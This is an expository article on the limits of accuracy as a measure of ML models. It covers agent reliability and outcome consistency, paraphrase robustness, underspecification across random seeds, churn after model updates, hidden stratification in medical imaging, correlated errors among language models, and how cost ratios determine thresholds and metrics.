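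An agent with a large gap between the measures already finds the solution some of the time. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), such a gap can be a reason to train the agent to succeed more often, but pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent will achieve after training. Many evaluations cannot reveal the gap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting only the success rate of a first attempt, and too often from a single run.

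### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors.

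Their outcome consistency score measures how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. For a task with success rate *p*, it is

*outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²*

and the overall score is the average over tasks. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, the score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. That does not mean that the runs agree only 36% of the time. Two runs both succeed with probability 0.64 and both fail with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. The formula rescales agreement so that 50%, the rate for a coin toss, becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. With five runs, a task can receive only three different scores.

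| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

This score also depends on the number of runs. With one run, every task scores 1, because there is no second result to compare. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, five runs give an average score of about 0.49, since the agent will often succeed all five times by chance. More runs bring the average closer to 0.36.

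Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. The researchers also combined their measures into an overall reliability score, which improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

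Part of the difference between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1. If a better model solves a hard task three times in five where its predecessor never did, accuracy on that task rises from 0% to 60%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Robustness averages three tests, covering tool failures, changes in data format and paraphrases. Most models already score near the maximum on the tool failure and data format tests, so the two ninths of the overall score that come from these tests have little room to rise.

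These points weaken the comparison of trends, but they don't explain the low consistency. An agent that solves a task on three of five identical attempts is unreliable on that task, however the researchers combine their scores. The figures may even overstate consistency, because Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could. They note that an agent set up for the highest accuracy might need some randomness and so be less consistent.

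The paraphrase test can hide the same cancelling flips as ordinary accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues define its score as

*prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on original instructions*

with a maximum of 1. In the opening example, this is 80% ÷ 80%, a perfect score, although rewording changed the result on 20 questions. The maximum hides more. If rewording cost a model 10 right answers and gained it 15, the ratio would be 85 ÷ 80, and the score would still be 1. Outcome consistency avoids this problem because it compares the runs of each task before averaging over tasks. A similar calculation for the paraphrases would need only the results for each task in both forms.

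A weak agent can therefore look very robust. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, part of a public dashboard for the study, lists an accuracy of 20.5% on the 26 airline tasks, a prompt robustness of 1.000 and an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists about twice the accuracy for the newer model, 42.3%, but a prompt robustness of only 0.737 and an outcome consistency of 0.423. Anyone choosing by stability alone would pick the older model, which fails about four times out of five. The comparison is rough because the pages come from different editions of the dashboard.

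### What a stability score leaves out

A model that always declines to answer is just as stable as one that labels every photo "panda". In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B came close to always declining on SimpleQA: it declined 97% of the questions and answered only 0.4% correctly. Its result changed between the original and the paraphrases on 1.8% of questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1, which answered 38.3% correctly. Worst-case accuracy is harder to misread than a pure stability score, because a model must be both correct and consistent to do well on it.

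Variants can also change a question's meaning, so a different answer may be correct. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase TruthfulQA questions and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The share that did ranged from 65% for Qwen2.5-3B to 99% for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B reached 99% largely by staying close to the original wording, and near copies are a weak test of whether a model can handle new wording.

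Faghih and colleagues checked whether bad paraphrases explained their results by repeating the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to agree that the meaning was the same. They conclude that the pattern held. It did for the weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, whose rate of changed results was 12.7% with the first filter and 12.8% with the second. The rate fell sharply for the steadiest models, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The stricter filter left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, which may account for some of the drop. But when a model rarely changes its answer, even a few faulty paraphrases can cause a large share of the changes a test finds.

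Faults in scoring, such as those Hua and colleagues found, can also make a steady answer look like a flip.

Some studies retest a model only on the questions it got right at first, so they can find losses but no gains. In the opening example, such a study would report that rewording turned 10 of the 80 right answers wrong, or 12.5%. The figure is correct, but it could suggest that the model does worse on reworded questions, when its accuracy is the same on the original and reworded sets.

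Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors, and tried it on several other models. On TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, one such paraphrase produced a wrong answer in 4.5% of cases. With five paraphrases, at least one produced a wrong answer in 11.9%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 24.6% and 68.2%. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, since these paraphrases were designed to cause errors. The rise from one paraphrase to five is the more general result, and it shows that a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

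A model can also pass every variant in a test and still fail on many other wordings of the same question. If it would fail on 31% of all possible wordings, it would still answer eight randomly chosen ones correctly about one time in twenty. Eight successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly a third on that question, though a test with many questions gives a much better estimate of the average failure rate.

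### When an average is enough

An average can be the right measure for comparing models. Faghih and colleagues found that original accuracy closely followed mean accuracy across their 13 models, and they consider original accuracy a sound basis for comparing overall ability, apart from some local changes in rank. If one model scores 76% and another 29%, a shift of a few points from rewording will not change their order. Such a shift could change the order of models only two or three points apart, so the mean over several wordings is a better basis for comparing them than any single wording.

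An average is also enough when only the total number of errors matters. A company that sorts a million holiday photos may not care which 5% end up in the wrong album, or whether it would be a different 5% tomorrow, but an airline that uses an agent to handle refunds has to care. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and refuses it on the other two. The average approval rate doesn't help a customer who was refused when someone else with the same request was approved.

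Stability also affects what an owner can do about errors. If an agent with 60% accuracy always fails on the same tasks, the owner can find those tasks and give them to people. If the agent instead has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the owner has no particular set of tasks to reassign. But stability isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a tool for generating ideas would be of little use if it always produced the same list.

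A standard statistical test does not replace a count of flips. McNemar's test compares two sets of results on the same questions, using only the questions that changed. Its basic form is

*(losses − gains)² ÷ (losses + gains)*

and a large value is evidence that one set is better than the other. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the test to check whether a change in setup alters how many tasks an agent solves on every run. In the opening example, the result is (10 − 10)² ÷ 20, or zero. That is the right answer to the question of whether rewording made the model better or worse, but it would also be zero with one loss and one gain. Reporting losses and gains separately answers both questions, and the same two counts can show where two different models disagree.

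## Models with equal accuracy that make different mistakes

Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs make ten errors each, but not necessarily on the same inputs. In a two-class task they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is 20 minus twice the number of errors they share.

| Errors in common | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
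| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If two models are each 90% accurate on 100 inputs and their errors are independent, they share about one error (10% of 10%) and disagree on about 18 inputs. A small difference in accuracy hardly narrows the range of possible disagreement. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of models with 90% and 91% accuracy, which can disagree on 1% to 19% of inputs.

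An accuracy figure therefore leaves open which of many equally accurate models its owner has, and which people or cases bear the errors.

### Many models that pass the same test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a test from the same source as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at a rate of

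*β − 1/D*

where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is how many days people stay infectious on average. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. For example, a β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the standard epidemic model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. Fitting the early data perfectly can't settle which forecast is right.

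D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a huge photo collection, varying only the random start of its final training. They ran stress tests on the copies to check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photos of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

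| Test | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Severe change in contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Severe change in brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16.0% of ordinary photos and 50.9% of ObjectNet photos. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements were probably between two wrong labels, since each copy labeled only about a quarter of those photos correctly.

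*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely observed pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data. Wrong labels and irrelevant features in the training data can reverse it. The table fits the usual pattern, because BiT beats ResNet50 on every test. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between the two designs but a very poor one for choosing among 50 copies of the same design. Even on ordinary photos, picking the copy with the best score helps little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that "lucky" seeds raised accuracy on a particular test set but not on new data from the same source.

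In medicine, the choice between equally accurate models can change a patient's diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in sets of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases on which the 50 networks did not all give the same answer ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

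A case counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so two randomly chosen networks would disagree less often than these figures suggest. The networks also may not all have been equally accurate. The ultrasound test had only 156 images, and for the design with 50% unstable cases, the statistical method could not distinguish a network with an error rate of 7.1% from one with 17%. A second method, McNemar's test, found more differences between networks, but in every set there was at least one network it could not distinguish from the best.

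### Answers that change after an update

Retraining a model or installing a new version also changes which mistakes the model makes. Churn is the share of inputs on which the old and new versions give different answers. Adam and Haibe-Kains (2023) use the word more narrowly in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, to mean new errors on inputs that the old version got right.

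In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted these new errors in open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K and on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
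| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 559 | 132 (23.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | GSM8K | +4.8 | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

In the first row, accuracy barely changed, so about 260 wrong answers must have become right while 277 right ones became wrong. Gemma improved greatly, but a quarter of its previously right answers became wrong.

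The MMLU-Pro figures probably exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Llama 3 answered only 32% of these questions correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version would not reliably repeat. Sheng and Lu also took only one answer per question from each version, while *Beyond the Mean* (2026) argues that separating real changes from noise requires several runs of each question. Losses were much rarer where the old model answered most questions correctly, as Qwen did on GSM8K.

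An owner could keep the old version and use it for the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, and only one showed a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. They had also picked the warning signal after seeing the results. In another case accuracy fell slightly, because going back to the old version also discarded correct answers from the new one.

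*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a training method for image models that is meant to prevent negative flips, which are inputs the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong. When a model learns new classes, its decision boundaries move, and answers with small margins change first. The method preserves the margins of the old classes, but the model may then learn the new classes less well.

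### Errors that fall on one group

Even a model that never changes can concentrate its errors on a few kinds of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The network's overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87.

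A radiologist who looked through the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. With a drain in the picture the AUC was 0.94, and without one it was 0.77. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. (The three figures are not strictly comparable. If they all used the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be about 0.91.)

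The paper calls such unlabelled subgroups with different results "hidden stratification". Another network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

If the groups are known, a tester can report worst-group accuracy, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy across subgroups chosen in advance. Worst-case accuracy, by contrast, concerns variants of a single input. A common test is Waterbirds, in which most training photos show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that a conventionally trained network had an average accuracy of 90.7% on the test photos, but only 64.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

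*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem in programs that detect fake news. Two detectors had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but in their worst subject areas they scored 86.96% and 89.66%. A third averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

A low score on the worst group can also be due to chance. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time in each of nine subject areas, and the test has 40 articles per area. Its worst area will typically score about 83% by chance alone. The lowest score tends to drop further when the tester defines more groups or makes them smaller.

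Worst-group accuracy also misses groups that nobody has defined. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find them. Experts can label likely subgroups before the test or search the errors for patterns afterwards, or a program can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. Their clustering recovered the known chest-drain subgroup, with drains in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. However, it failed to separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

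More recent work deals with groups that hospital records do not identify. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for subgroups when records are missing or incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these records do not capture differences in the image signal itself. Clustering a network's internal representations may also miss these differences, because training tends to make the network less sensitive to them. For language models, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that public leaderboards rarely report results by subgroup.

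The choice among equally accurate models can also affect who bears the errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy for one of the skin types varied more between copies than chance would easily explain, though they call this result exploratory.

### When agreement is useful

Disagreement among models can help find errors. If three models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they share all their errors, the vote is no better than one model. The models can also abstain when they disagree and pass the case to a person.

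Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that answered only when all members agreed. Their answers were right more often than those of single networks, and in most set-ups two such groups also agreed with each other more often than two single networks did. However, some patients got no automatic answer because the networks disagreed. On chest X-rays, all the networks also got some of the same cases wrong, so there was no disagreement to flag those cases for a doctor.

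Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

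*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which limits how many errors a vote can correct. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

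There is weaker evidence of a similar pattern in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If an error is the gap between a stated probability and what happened, some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

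Disagreement can also serve as a rough measure of accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained copies disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photos but had an error rate of 24.1%, so disagreement would have made them look too accurate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that stated probabilities did not match observed frequencies on unfamiliar data, but that agreement still ranked models well, so it can help show which model is worse even when it can't show how bad that model is.

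Some researchers instead try to remove the disagreement. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that one algorithm made pairs of models give almost identical predictions. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. A patient's result then depends less on which model the hospital chose. But if the reconciled models make the same mistake, doctors can't detect it by comparing the models' predictions.

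Voting and abstention may not benefit every group. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that combining networks often helped the already advantaged group most. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, though it works better when the groups start with equal accuracy.

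When many organisations use similar models, they can also make the same mistake about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and accurate models would rightly agree to reject them. But when one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the other firms' models are also more likely to do so.

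## Unequal error costs and the choice of threshold and metric

Anyone who uses the weld-inspection model has to decide how much worse a missed crack is than a false alarm. That decision determines which threshold the model should use.

Suppose a model gives each person a probability *p* of having a disease. Suppose also that it is calibrated, so that of all the people it puts at 20%, about 20% have the disease. If correct answers cost nothing, then

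*expected cost of answering "yes" = (1 − p) × cost of a false positive*

*expected cost of answering "no" = p × cost of a false negative*

"Yes" is the cheaper answer when *p* is above

*c = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)*

This cost ratio, *c*, is also the best threshold for a calibrated model. If both errors cost the same, *c* is 0.5. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, *c* is 1/20, or 0.05.

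Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version of this rule that includes the costs of correct answers. He points out that it can be right to act as if one answer is true when another is more probable. With a threshold of 0.05, the model should raise an alarm for a person with a predicted probability of 6%, even though 94 of every 100 such alarms will be false. Software often starts from a threshold of 0.5 instead, as does scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. Its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice for the task at hand.

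The same calculation shows how much a flip matters. Giving the answer with the higher expected cost to a person whose true probability is *p* adds an expected cost equal to the distance between *p* and the threshold *c*, multiplied by the sum of the two error costs. With costs of 1 and 19, answering "no" for a person at 6% adds only 0.2, because 6% is close to the threshold of 5%. But if a slightly different scan leads the model to answer "no" for a person at 60%, the flip adds 11. Two models with the same flip rate can therefore differ greatly in the harm their flips cause.

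### A screening example

Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test, 100 of them have the disease, and a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. A model catches 90% of the cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy people. The table compares the model with giving everyone the same answer, using the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
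|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 100 | 0 | 99% | 1,900 |
| Model | 10 | 990 | 90% | 1,180 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

Always answering "no" beats the model by nine points of accuracy but costs 720 more. Only 90 of the model's 1,080 alarms are true, but that rate of 8.3% is above the 5% threshold, so acting on the alarms costs less than ignoring them.

The counts also show how bad a miss must be for the model to be worth using. If a miss costs as much as *k* false alarms, always answering "no" costs 100*k*, and the model costs 990 + 10*k*. The two are equal when *k* is 11. The cost ratio, a false alarm's cost divided by the sum of both costs, is then 1/12, or 8.3%, which is also the share of alarms that are true. The model is the cheapest of the three policies when *k* is between 11 and 891. Above 891, always answering "yes" is cheapest.

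These figures leave out the cost of the test itself. The model saves 720 over 10,000 people, or 0.072 each, so the test would outweigh the gain if its cost per person were more than about a fourteenth of the cost of a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how to subtract this "test harm" from a model's benefit.

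Only the ratio of the two costs affects which answer is best, so it is convenient to scale them to add up to 1. A false positive then costs *c*, a false negative costs 1 − *c*, and

*expected cost = c × share of false positives + (1 − c) × share of false negatives*

where both shares are of everyone tested. When *c* is 1/2, the expected cost is half the error rate, so

*accuracy = 1 − 2 × expected cost at c = 1/2*

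*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity, which it credits to earlier work, to argue that judging a model by accuracy involves an assumption about error costs. A court that chose a prediction model by its accuracy would be treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

### What belongs in a cost

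People can easily get the costs themselves wrong. Elkan's example is a set of German credit records, which scikit-learn still uses to teach threshold setting. The records came with this table of costs for a bank:

| | Customer would default | Customer would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Bank grants the loan | 5 | 0 |

If the bank refuses a loan, its cash flow is the same whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two entries in the first row should be equal. The table mixes two baselines, because the 5 is money the bank loses and the 1 is profit it fails to earn. Elkan recommends measuring every entry from the bank's position before it decides. Refusing then costs nothing in either column, and granting the loan brings a profit of 1 if the customer repays or a loss of 5 if the customer defaults.

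The mistake does not change the threshold. With either set of costs, the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6, because the difference between refusing and granting within each column is the same in both tables. But the mistake does distort totals. Elkan compares four customers, one for each cell of the table, with four who all receive loans and repay them. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the faulty table shows a difference of 6. The faulty table can therefore be used to compare two models on the same customers, but not a bank's results in two different years.

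### What each metric implies about costs

Accuracy is one of many ways to summarize a model's errors in a single number, and each involves its own assumptions about error costs and prevalence.

| Metric | What it implies about costs | Role of prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A miss and a false alarm cost the same | Makes figures from different populations hard to compare |
| Balanced accuracy | A miss costs (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence false alarms | Sets the cost ratio |
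| Precision | Misses cost nothing, unless the number of alarms is fixed | Precision falls as cases become rarer |
| F1 | The cost ratio depends on the model's own F1 | F1 usually falls as cases become rarer |
| ROC area | For a calibrated model, the cost ratios follow its own scores | The area itself stays the same |
| Net benefit | One stated cost ratio | As in the test data |
| Brier score | Every cost ratio from 0 to 1 counts equally | As in the test data |

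Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of healthy people whom the model clears. In the screening example, one more miss lowers recall by 1/100, and one more false alarm lowers the share of healthy people cleared by 1/9,900. A miss therefore counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio follows from the 1% prevalence rather than from anyone's choice. The Youden index, which adds the same two shares and subtracts one, weights the two errors in the same ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, class the Youden index as a measure of accuracy and distinguish it from a model's utility, which depends on the consequences of using the model.

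Precision is the share of alarms that are true, 8.3% in the example. It would rise to 50% if the prevalence were 10% instead of 1%, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among healthy people. A model can achieve high precision by raising alarms only for the few people with the highest scores, even if it misses many cases.

Precision works well when the number of alarms is fixed. If a hospital has 20 free intensive-care beds, every model selects 20 patients. One more true case among the 20 means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss, so the model that selects the most true cases is best at any cost ratio. Flores and colleagues prove that in this situation precision, recall and expected cost rank models in the same order.

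F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is low whenever either of them is low. It equals

*2 × true positives ÷ (number of alarms + number of true cases)*

In the screening example, this is 180 ÷ 1,180, or 0.15. Suppose the model raises one more alarm, for a person whose probability of having the disease is *p*. On average the top of the fraction grows by 2*p* and the bottom grows by 1, so F1 rises only if *p* is more than half the current F1. A model that can reach an F1 of 0.8 therefore does best with a threshold of 0.4, and one that can reach only 0.2 does best with a threshold of 0.1. The weaker model gets the lower threshold, as if its missed cases did more harm, although the disease and the treatment are the same. Variants of F1 that give more weight to recall have a lower best threshold, but it still depends on the quality of the model.

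The ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy people who receive a false alarm, at every threshold. It comes from post-war radar research, and psychologists and radiologists adopted it before machine learning researchers did. The area under the curve (AUC) is the ranking measure that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used for the chest X-rays. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not show whether the probabilities are right. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a patient whose risk is 40% would be told 4%, and may refuse a biopsy that would have found a dangerous cancer.

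The area can also look reassuring when true cases are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low false positive rate can still mean many false positives. In the screening example, even a rate of 1% would produce 99 false positives, about as many as there are people with the disease.

The area's implications for costs are stranger. Flores and colleagues build on a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model

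*ROC area = 1 − (average expected cost ÷ (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)))*

where the average uses the model's own scores as the cost ratios. If most of a model's scores lie below 2%, the average mostly describes people who consider a miss at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Another model, tested on the same patients but with more spread-out scores, has its costs averaged over different ratios. A model trained to predict who has cancer has no information about how bad it would be to miss one, so its scores are a poor source for that judgement.

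The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise. It also has a meaning in terms of costs. Take a true case to which the model gives a probability *s*, and suppose that each user sets the threshold at their own cost ratio *c*. The model misses the case for every user whose *c* is above *s*, and each miss costs 1 − *c*. Adding up these costs over all ratios from *s* to 1 gives (1 − *s*)² ÷ 2, which is half the squared error. The same sum works for healthy people, so the Brier score is twice the average expected cost over all cost ratios, with every ratio from 0 to 1 counting equally. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this theorem, though it appears in their proof. It makes no difference to how models rank.)

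Log loss, the measure most often used to train classifiers, is a similar average that gives much more weight to extreme cost ratios. If the model gives a true case a probability of 0.1%, the Brier score adds almost 1, its maximum for one case, while log loss adds 6.9 and has no maximum. Log loss therefore suits someone who fears rare disasters, but a single overconfident error can dominate the result.

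### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check which of these measures researchers reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML (55.8%) and FAccT (61.3%). At CHIL, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss to evaluate a model, and at ICML fewer than 5% did.

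Flores and colleagues argue that most real decisions concern one case at a time and have no settled threshold, so accuracy and ROC area are poor choices for them. Their review supports the first half of that argument only loosely. The researchers used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reread the papers the first model had picked out. It classified nearly all of them as involving independent decisions, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because it took more complex reasoning. People checked only a handful of papers and found that the counts for accuracy and ROC area were reliable, while those for precision and recall sometimes depended on judgement. The review is good evidence of what researchers report but weaker evidence that they report the wrong metrics, since a paper that compares two training methods may not concern a particular decision.

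### From ROC curves to decision curves

Twenty-six years before those papers appeared, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) examined standard learning methods on standard test data in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They reported serious concerns about using accuracy to compare classifiers and recommended ROC analysis instead. If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is at least as good whatever the error costs and the prevalence. If the curves cross, the better model depends on both.

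*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* turned this into a practical method for people who do not know the costs in advance. The method keeps the models that would be best under some combination of costs and prevalence, and combines them into a hybrid that does at least as well as the best single model under any target conditions. The owner must still eventually learn the conditions to know which part of the hybrid to use.

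Elkan's 2001 paper addressed how to make each decision rather than how to compare curves. The most common way to make a model take costs into account was to change the mix of examples in its training data. Elkan proved that moving a model's threshold from 0.5 to *c* this way requires multiplying the number of negative examples by *c* ÷ (1 − *c*), which for a threshold of 0.05 means keeping one in 19. But he also argued that changing the mix has little effect on two standard learning methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. For both, he advised training on the data as they are, obtaining good probabilities, and then applying the threshold. One advantage is that a later change in costs requires only a new threshold.

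In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which has become common in medical research. It uses a measure called net benefit:

*net benefit = (true positives − false positives × c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ number of people*

In the screening example, the 990 false alarms offset 52.1 true positives, so the net benefit is (90 − 52.1) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0038. The model is worth as much as a test that finds 38 of the 100 cases and raises no false alarms. Always answering "no" has a net benefit of zero. Dividing the 720 saved by the 19 that each miss costs also gives 38, so at a fixed *c*, net benefit and expected cost rank models identically.

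A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, using the prediction model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers.

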